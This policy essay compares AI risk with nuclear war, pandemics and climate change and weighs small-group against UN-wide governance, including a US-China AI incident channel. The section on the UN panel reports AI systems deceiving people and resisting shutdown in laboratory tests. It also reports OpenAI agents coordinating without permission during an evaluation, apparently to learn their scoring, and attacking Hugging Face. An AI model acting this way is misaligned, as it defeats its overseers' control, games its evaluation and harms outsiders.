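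The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group is more likely to get a shared benefit if one member gains enough from it to pay for it alone. Suppose a system for detecting runaway AI agents costs $2 billion and prevents $20 billion of expected harm, a quarter of it in the United States. The United States would gain $5 billion and should pay for the system even if nobody else contributed. If 193 countries shared the gain equally, each would get about $100 million and would wait for the others to pay.

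Olson's reasoning is less welcome for small countries, because it implies that a small group will tend to stop paying for safety measures when its own members are safe enough. A second measure might also cost $2 billion but prevent only $6 billion of harm, again a quarter of it American. The world would gain from it, but Washington, acting for itself, would not buy it, because the United States would avoid only $1.5 billion of harm.

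National governments and small groups of states can also keep sensitive findings secret more easily. The details of a test showing that a model can help design a pathogen may themselves help terrorists, and no government would circulate them to all 193 UN delegations. In the FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that Britain's AI Security Institute already works "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading companies, sharing expertise and research.

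A serious difficulty for this case is that no single group of states has all these advantages. Allies share secrets most easily and agree most quickly, but the governments that matter most for frontier AI are rivals. Britain and the United States can share test results, but they can't slow a Chinese laboratory. Together, the United States and China could slow nearly every leading laboratory, but they trust each other too little to share much. Miliband evidently doesn't think a small group is enough, since he also told the Council that Britain was working towards a single set of global principles and standards.

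### The US-China arrangement on AI incidents

Two days after the Council meeting, the rivals China and the United States tried dealing with AI directly. Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced eight results. The seventh was on AI. According to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they agreed to hold an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November 2026, and to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

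The idea came through economic officials. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a notification system to the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, when they met in New York the weekend before, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Worries at the time included cyberattacks, biological misuse, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure. *Nou acord între SUA și China pentru inteligența artificială* (Ion, 2026) reports that Bessent wanted each side to tell the other about incidents that affected national security, and that he spoke of more transparency between the two leading AI powers.

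The two governments therefore went from a proposal to an announcement in about a week, which no UN body could match. They were quick partly because they agreed on so little. According to VietNamNet, neither has explained what counts as an incident, how the channel will work or which agency will use it. The Chinese text sets no date for opening the channel and creates no duty to use it. Under the published terms, Washington would not have to alert Beijing if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network. The United States and the Soviet Union were far more specific in 1971, when each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

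The United States and China don't use the same name for the subject. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and says the leaders agreed on that term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Trump said that he and Xi had spent little time on AI, much of it on the new name, VietNamNet reports, citing the Russian broadcaster RT. He also ruled out sharing American advances. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said at the White House that it must stay "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

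A vaguely defined channel between the US and China can still be useful. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts value such working groups as a way to keep problems from escalating. If a runaway American AI agent disrupted a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake the disruption for a deliberate attack, and a call from Washington could prevent retaliation. But the call would come after engineers had lost control of the agent, and the channel does nothing to prevent that.

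### What China and Russia want

China took the opposite side from the United States in the Security Council. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a consensus-based system of global governance as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency plans, CNews reports. He attacked exclusive "small circles" that force countries to pick a side, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). He warned that rival camps would end up with incompatible systems, endangering everyone's security. A week earlier, China's foreign ministry had called the UN the main channel for AI governance, according to Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*.

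China then made an agreement with just one other country. The two policies are compatible, since a hotline doesn't rule out a treaty. But Fu's position also suits Chinese interests. Chinese companies are winning users around the world with cheap models, and they would lose customers if countries split into camps. A system based on consensus would also let Beijing block any rule it disliked.

*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, provides better evidence of real concern. In November 2026 it published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The journal's main readers are party members, so the essay is less likely than a UN speech to be a performance for foreigners, though it doesn't commit the government to anything.

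Russia agrees with parts of both positions. According to Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), Russia's representative told the Council that people must keep control of AI but that each state should decide how, and that any dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Russia's UN mission objected even to the Council as a forum, arguing that the Council's Western members might impose a self-interested approach on everyone else, RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) reports. In October, according to mosregtoday.ru's *Небензя*, the Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, saw no convincing reason for new limits on military AI, a position far from Polyansky's warning a year earlier.

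The United States opposes global rules on AI and Russia opposes new rules on its military use, so a binding universal agreement looks out of reach for now. That is probably the best practical argument for starting with a small group of states. But a group without the United States would be nearly useless, so moving to a smaller forum doesn't remove the main obstacle, which is US opposition.

### What two states can contain

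Even a United States and China that cooperated fully could contain some dangers much better than others.

| Danger | What the two could do alone | Where they would need others |
|---|---|---|
| A runaway system that looks like a military attack | Warn each other at once | Other nuclear powers, if the system struck them |
| Loss of control at a leading company | Test and inspect their own companies; agree not to race | Countries that host data centres, or that escaped agents attack |
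| Engineered pathogens | Keep dangerous abilities out of their companies' models | DNA suppliers and AI developers everywhere else |
| Extreme concentration of power | Promise to respect each other's sovereignty | Everyone else, since these two stand to gain the most power |
| Severe economic disruption | Support their own workers | Governments whose citizens lose work to foreign companies they can't tax |

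The United States and China can do most about dangers that begin inside a frontier laboratory, and least about those that arise once a model is in general use. According to Minfin's *ИИ может выйти из-под контроля* (2026), Hugging Face fought off OpenAI's agents with a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. In that case the restrictions hindered a defender, but an attacker could switch to a less restricted model just as easily. Washington therefore can't contain misuse without Beijing, which is urging countries to share open-source AI more widely.

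Other countries may also refuse to stay dependent. The New Indian Express' *AI risks, Iran war to take center stage at UN* reports that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called at the General Assembly for an open-source frontier model that relies on neither the United States nor China, so that nobody becomes a "vassal". If Washington and Beijing agreed to withhold dangerous abilities, a European model could make them available anyway. A closed agreement between the two would give France one more reason to build such a model. Chip supply also depends on other countries, since the most advanced factories are in Taiwan and rely on Dutch machines. The smallest group that could control frontier AI therefore has more than two members, but far fewer than the UN's 193.

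States outside a small group would lose early warning, as Australia's experience suggests, and a say in the standards their hospitals and banks would have to follow. Macron also wants countries to be able to audit the models they use instead of depending on a few private companies, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, told the Security Council that it should not wait for a collapse before organising a collective defence, The News International reports. Liberia would be very unlikely to get a seat in any small group that Washington and Beijing chose.

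One remedy is for a few states to negotiate an agreement and then open it to all. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain wrote the partial test ban treaty of 1963, and more than a hundred other countries later joined. Those countries got cleaner air and a legal commitment from the two superpowers, but had no say in the text. They had more leverage over the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, because it could work only if states without nuclear weapons signed it. In return for signing, they obtained promises of disarmament and access to civilian nuclear technology. States outside the small group will have similar leverage over an AI agreement where those building AI need their laboratories, data centres or police.

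The Center on International Cooperation sees AI governance moving at three scales at once: coalitions of like-minded states, such as the one behind the Finnish and Norwegian call, the deal between Washington and Beijing, and the UN's new universal processes. AI's place on the agenda can differ at each scale because the same effort achieves different things. If Trump and Xi spent an hour on inspecting laboratories, they could change what the leading companies build. The General Assembly can't do that while the United States refuses, but an hour there might help pay for vaccines. In the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders gave much of their summits to nuclear arms while the UN worked on decolonisation and development, and neither had to adopt the other's priorities. AI could likewise rank first for the leaders in Washington and Beijing without ranking first at the UN, though by Trump's own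 account of the September summit, it doesn't yet rank first for him.

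## How large and how near the risk is beside other global risks

Whether Trump and Xi should give more time to AI than to other dangers depends partly on how likely AI is to cause a disaster, and how soon. Experts and forecasters have put the probability anywhere from well under 1 per cent to more than half, mostly because they had different disasters, dates and speeds of progress in mind.

### Six hazards side by side

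In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. RAND's resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), compared six hazards by their consequences, their likelihood and the quality of the evidence.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
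| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Climate change | 2°C of warming likely, catastrophic for some regions but not globally; more than 4°C under 1% | Good on near-term temperatures, weaker on tipping points and later decades |
| Pandemics | Human behaviour is raising it; better medicine may limit the severity | Strong for natural outbreaks, thin for laboratory accidents and engineered germs |
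| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear geological record, with gaps |
| Large asteroid or comet | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation |

Heads of government worry least about the hazards that have precise probability estimates. Over 30 years, the chance of a supereruption is about 0.2 per cent, and the chance of a large asteroid or comet impact is about 0.0003 per cent. Leaders have worried about nuclear war for eighty years, although nobody can say whether its probability is negligible or above 80 per cent. The lack of a reliable estimate for AI risk is therefore a poor reason to keep it off their agenda.

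Weak evidence about a risk may be a reason to respond to it differently. Willis and colleagues advise governments to write plans where the evidence is adequate and to fund research where it isn't. They listed food stockpiles for nuclear war and faster development of vaccines and drugs for pandemics. They marked response and recovery "not applicable" for AI, because nobody knew what kind of disaster a government would be recovering from.

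They also say AI worsens nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, which makes a clean ranking impossible. If a terrorist used a chatbot to design a virus, the deaths would count under both AI and pandemics.

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than a thousand people from business, government, universities and charities in 2025 which risks they expected to be most severe. They ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th over the next two years but fifth over the next ten. Respondents did not estimate probabilities or death tolls, so the ranking is better evidence of what influential people worry about than of how large the risk is.

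### The 2022 tournament

The best-known attempt to have the same people estimate the risk from several hazards is the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on questions that resolve within about two years. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them, with bonuses for persuading others.

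In these forecasts, a catastrophe is the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction is a population below 5,000. The medians below cover the period to 2100. Those for AI come from Hadshar, those for nuclear risk from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, those for biorisk from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the totals from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The experts in each row are specialists in that hazard.

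| Cause | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

The experts rated AI the most likely cause of both human extinction and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters thought nuclear war nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. This may be because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests, people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, whereas a hostile AI could hunt them down. A president who cares about how many citizens die could therefore use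 the superforecasters' figures to rank nuclear war above AI, while a philosopher who cares about lost generations could use them to rank AI higher.

Neither group is a neutral sample. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated extinction from AI as a leading concern, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The hundredfold gap on extinction from engineered pathogens relies on the answers of only seven biology experts in the final survey. People also tend to specialise in dangers that already alarm them. Superforecasters don't have that bias, but nobody knows whether skill at predicting next year's elections helps people forecast risks as far ahead as the end of the century.

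The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored experts' and superforecasters' predictions on the 38 questions that had resolved. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, including this one, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25 per cent and superforecasters about 10 per cent.

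This is some reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of how fast AI will improve, but not their forecasts of how dangerous it will be, because the researchers found no link between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk.

### How much depends on speed

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

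The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's estimate of the chance that, by 2100, AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The estimate was 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause, the estimate under rapid progress was 15 per cent. AI's share of all catastrophic risk, calculated separately for each expert, had a median of about 30 per cent under slow progress and two thirds under rapid progress.

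This is probably the most useful result available for ranking AI against other global risks. If AI progresses rapidly, the typical expert thinks it more dangerous than nuclear war, pandemics and all other risks combined, which supports putting it first. If progress is slow, AI is one of several large dangers and belongs on a short list. People who accept the same estimates of harm can therefore disagree about the agenda because they expect different speeds. The shares also depend on which catastrophes are attributed to AI. Some panellists thought AI so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated war and disease as large risks in their own right.

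Even experts imagining very fast AI progress place most of the danger after 2030. Their median forecast is 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100, or roughly 0.2 per cent a year until 2050 and 0.1 per cent a year afterwards. The tournament's medians for nuclear catastrophe come to between 0.05 and 0.1 per cent a year. Supporters of putting AI first can answer that decisions made before 2030 will determine the risk afterwards, which may well be true, but these figures can't confirm it.

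### Which speed to expect

The newest evidence suggests rapid progress, at least in research on AI itself. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

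Five days later the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the contributors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the contributor with the earliest forecast had given only a 50 per cent chance of its arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Digg reported that on 25 November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. By this he means roughly a system that can do the mental work an ordinary person can.

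These estimates are less independent than they look. The AI Futures Project's main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If that laboratory is Anthropic, the Project's forecast and METR's finding rest largely on the same events. A group that moves its forecast dates by a year or more in a single update could also move them back.

The institute's larger panel expects a much slower transition. Its median expert put the arrival of AGI at 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel answered before the November evidence came out, and it may expect AI's abilities to arrive later than they will. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to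 solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. One early success can't refute a 60 per cent forecast, but together with the Olympiad it suggests that forecasters tend to underestimate AI at problems with checkable answers.

Fast progress in mathematics and coding would not be enough to bring about the institute's rapid scenario, which also requires machines that match people at physical work. Legg could be right about 2028 and the world in 2030 could still fall between the two scenarios, a case for which the institute has published no risk figures. AI's share of total risk now seems more likely to be near the upper end of the 30 per cent to two thirds range than it did a year ago.

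### What 272 AI experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports much gloomier figures. The study used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

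The experts considered 24 areas of risk, from loss of privacy to cyberattacks, but estimated severity only in areas they knew. For each of these areas, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

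The panel gave 18 of the 24 areas at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome without new measures. With new measures, five areas stayed above 10 per cent, and all 24 were at 5 per cent or more.

| Area of risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralised power | 18% | 11% |
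| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |

The other two areas above 10 per cent after mitigation were environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The panel worried at least as much about people using AI to attack or rule others as about systems that pursue their own goals. The study ranks AI risks only against one another, so it can't show how AI compares with war or climate change. Its 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and the tournament's 4 per cent for nuclear war refer to different events.

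The Delphi study defined "catastrophic" as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The tournament's threshold was much higher, at about 800 million deaths in today's population. Covid-19 far exceeded the Delphi study's threshold but fell far short of the tournament's. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, asked about more than a million direct deaths in a single year. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, cites a threshold of 10 million lives or $10 trillion in damage.

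The financial test is especially easy to meet. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and five such years would total more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some AI risks already cost more than that each year.

Even so, the Delphi panel was unusually pessimistic. The institute's experts gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together, these imply about a 15 per cent chance by 2031 from any use of AI. The Delphi panel gave each of two areas alone a more than 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, with a death threshold 20,000 times as high. The Delphi study's wider definition may explain some of the gap, since a slow slide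 into dictatorship could count as catastrophic there without being an "event".

Some of the gap also arises because Saeri and colleagues report means, while the institute reports medians. If nine experts say 1 per cent and the tenth says 90 per cent, the mean is 9.9 per cent and the median is 1 per cent. Selection probably adds to the gap. The researchers invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and a fifth of them completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves. People who accept an invitation to rate AI risks are likely to be more worried than those who ignore it.

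The 18 figures can't be added up, either. If the areas were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. If a catastrophe in one area would trigger all the others, the total could be little more than the highest single figure, 22 per cent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how the areas were linked, and they warn readers against inferring a high total.

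The benefit of mitigation is similarly hard to interpret. The panel judged that new measures would roughly halve many of the largest risks, but each expert had to imagine what "pragmatic" efforts would be. One might have pictured mandatory tests of new models, and another a treaty. The study is evidence that experts don't think disaster is inevitable, but it can't show which measure would be worth a leader's time.

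### The UN panel and the Hugging Face attack

The UN's scientific panel has published no probabilities. At the July 2026 *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*, co-chair Maria Ressa summarised the panel's findings: progress isn't slowing, power is concentrating, and "control is not guaranteed". She said that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters, and that in laboratory settings AI systems have deceived people and resisted being shut down.

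Bengio, the other co-chair, said there were still no known technical guarantees that AI would follow instructions or laws. He warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". This goes somewhat further on control than he had expected in May.

Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from different fields and 37 countries had to agree on every finding. The report is therefore good evidence that the problem is real, but weaker evidence of how AI ranks among global risks, since the members didn't compare it with any other danger and wrote the report in about a month and a half. Bengio described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but it tends to arrive after the technology has moved on.

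The attack on Hugging Face, a few weeks after the briefing, showed that some of these worries apply outside the laboratory. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated without permission during a cybersecurity evaluation, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. The case shows that large numbers of agents can coordinate against their developer's rules and harm an outsider. Willis and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was little empirical evidence about AI risk, which was fair at the time. There is more now, but it is still weak evidence about disasters that kill millions.

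### Forecasting what has never happened

A forecast that AI has a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100 can't be tested the way weather forecasts can. Weather forecasters make thousands of forecasts a year, so they can learn by checking whether it rains on about 30 per cent of the days to which they gave a 30 per cent chance. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be consistent with both a 3 per cent forecast and a 0.01 per cent forecast, and nobody would be left to check either one after an extinction.

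People also find very small probabilities hard to express. In a public survey connected with the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 per cent when the researchers asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds. The effect is probably smaller among experts and superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute hadn't tested either group. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed the methods behind such estimates and found that people who study existential risk often repeat claims based on poorly applied methods even when sounder estimates exist.

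Discussion doesn't seem to reduce disagreement about these risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that four months of argument in the tournament barely changed either side's views. The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller project with 22 people who disagreed about AI, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent.

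In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments well. They then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their views closer. The best one they found would be expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap. So a government that waits for the experts to agree will probably have to wait past 2030.

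The two groups disagreed mostly about timing. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. The worried group put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster from AI over the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. Someone with the sceptics' views could reasonably support decades of steady work on AI safety while opposing an emergency summit.

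The sceptics would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent if an independent body such as METR had concluded that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. They gave such a finding about a 1 per cent chance by 2030. The Hugging Face attack falls short of it, because breaking into a company's computers is different from surviving there despite its engineers' efforts. Still, the attack makes the chance they gave the finding look too low.

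When estimates differ this widely, the method a government chooses for combining them can change the result sevenfold. The simple average of 25 per cent and 0.1 per cent is about 12.6 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds, which Samotsvety's forecasters often use, gives less weight to the higher figure and comes to about 1.8 per cent.

AI ranks near the top of the list of extinction risks under most ways of treating the disagreement. Both averages are above the nuclear experts' 0.55 per cent for extinction through nuclear war. Even the sceptics' 0.1 per cent is slightly above the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war, though below the nuclear experts'. AI's rank among threats to a tenth of humanity is much less certain, because the superforecasters put nuclear war ahead there and the later panel's answer depends on speed.

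Rankings are also more reliable when the same person estimates every hazard. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens too, perhaps because they think civilisation is fragile. Comparing a pessimist's estimate for AI with an optimist's estimate for war would make AI look worse relative to war than either of them believes. The institute's 2026 method avoids this by calculating AI's share from each respondent's own answers.

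### Firmer evidence on pandemics and climate

The historical record of pandemics is of limited help in estimating future risk. Williams describes how the tournament's teams estimated the chance that a natural disease would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. Based on past plagues, they usually put it at about 0.3 per cent a year, which implies a 20 to 24 per cent chance by 2100. But they disagreed about which centuries to count and whether modern medicine had made the old rate obsolete. Superforecasters eventually settled on 3.6 per cent and biology experts on 8.1 per cent, both well below the chance implied by the historical rate.

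The evidence on engineered pathogens is nearly as thin as the evidence on AI. Published estimates of the chance of extinction, or a comparable disaster, from biological causes within about a century range from 0.01 to 3.3 per cent. Thin evidence is the main weakness in the case for putting AI on the agenda, but critics who would drop AI for that reason would also have to drop engineered pandemics, the kind many governments fear most.

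Climate scientists have much stronger evidence than anyone has about AI, but it concerns a different kind of danger. They have measured the warming so far, and their physical models predict the next few decades well. They can say that 2°C of warming is likely, and that heat, floods and failed harvests will get worse, with far more confidence than anyone can predict what AI will do in 2030. They are much less sure about tipping points, where a little extra warming sets off a large change that is hard to reverse.

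The strong evidence on climate therefore concerns harms that are nearly certain and that Willis and colleagues judge catastrophic for some regions but not for the whole world, while the evidence on AI concerns harms that may never happen but could be far larger. A minister in Tuvalu can defend putting climate first without disputing any estimate of AI risk, because most of the islands could be uninhabitable at a level of warming that RAND's researchers call likely.

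## How to compare the value of diplomatic effort across issues

A minister who accepts that AI is the most likely cause of human extinction must still decide whether the next summit should deal with AI, nuclear arms or vaccines. The choice depends on marginal value, the good done by the next unit of effort. The size of the danger is only one factor in that value, and philosophers, economists and charities have tried to quantify the others.

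### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The best-known method splits marginal value into three factors. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving devised it, and a careers charity gives a version with exact units in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*:

marginal value = importance × tractability × neglectedness

- Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do.
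- Tractability is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the effort on it.
- Neglectedness is the proportion by which one extra unit increases that effort, so it is high when few people work on the problem.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI and nuclear war each account for eight million expected deaths. Two hundred negotiators work on AI, and doubling their number would prevent 1 per cent of the deaths from AI, or 400 deaths for each extra negotiator. Four thousand work on nuclear arms, and doubling their number would prevent 10 per cent of the deaths from nuclear war, or 200 deaths for each extra negotiator. An extra negotiator would therefore do twice as much good on AI, even though the nuclear problem is ten times as tractable, because AI is twenty times as neglected.

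Neglect is a reason to prioritise a problem only if people neglect it for bad reasons. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes one possible bad reason. In its economic model, a higher risk of extinction makes people less patient, so they invest less in preventing it. A good reason would be that diplomats had looked at AI and found nothing the main powers would sign. Policymakers can't tell whether the reason is good or bad by counting negotiators.

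The result also depends on how broadly people define each problem. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones. Malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is one of the most promising parts of global health. A campaigner could make AI look good by comparing a US-China agreement on incident reports with "development", or look bad by comparing "AI governance" with measles vaccination.

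The test works best when each extra unit of effort does a little less good than the one before. *Against neglectedness* points out that some efforts, such as eliminating an infectious disease, yield most of their value at the end. A treaty that takes several summits to negotiate is similar.

In 2016, 80,000 Hours used the test to rate AI risk more than a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80 000 hours focus area recommendations*. But 80,000 Hours judges importance mainly by what matters to future generations, so a government that answers to living voters can't simply adopt its ranking.

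### What a cut in risk is worth to living people

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assess a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters with the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety. They leave future generations out of the calculation. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord.

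| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chance of a global catastrophe from the three causes in 100 years | at least 17% |
| The same chance per decade, if it is constant | about 1.85% |
| An American's chance of dying in one this decade | about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident |
| Cost of the package over the decade | under $400 billion |
| Assumed fall in the chance of a catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
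| American lives saved in expectation | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |

The package passes the cost-benefit test, and about four fifths of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. The figures for the value of a life and the discount rate are deliberately cautious, and with them the package needs to cut the risk by about 0.06 points to break even. Shulman and Thornley think a fall of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that fall, a value of $11.8 million a life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. They justify the figure of 0.1 points by arguing that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand worlds like ours. They have no data to support this claim, though it sounds modest.

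AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised spending, and pandemic defences for nearly all the rest. The pandemic spending has firmer support. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so spending $32 billion a year is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. No past event supports the AI spending in this way, but that spending would pay for itself if it cut the risk of catastrophe by even slightly less than 0.002 percentage points.

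The gap between the risks from AI and nuclear war narrows when deaths matter more than extinction, as it did in the forecasting tournament. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 10 per cent from AI and 0.1 per cent from nuclear war, but he gives full-scale nuclear war a 5 per cent chance. A government that counts only people alive today would therefore see AI as about twice as large a danger as nuclear war, and might reasonably spend more time on nuclear arms if talks on them were more promising than talks on AI.

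The chapter's discussion of cost sharing bears most directly on diplomacy. On the cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill. Negotiators who arranged the split would create value that no country could create by acting alone.

### How much to spend, and when to spend nothing

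The Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. His starting point is Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of the people it infected or threatened. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, builds this reasoning into a model in which people choose between consuming now and paying to lower a one-time risk of extinction. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

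s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. For values that Jones considers low (η = 0.01, δ = 1 per cent and V = 180), s is about 1.8 per cent of income.

The full model adds diminishing returns. In the baseline, the risk is 1 per cent at the end of a decade, money can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

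| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
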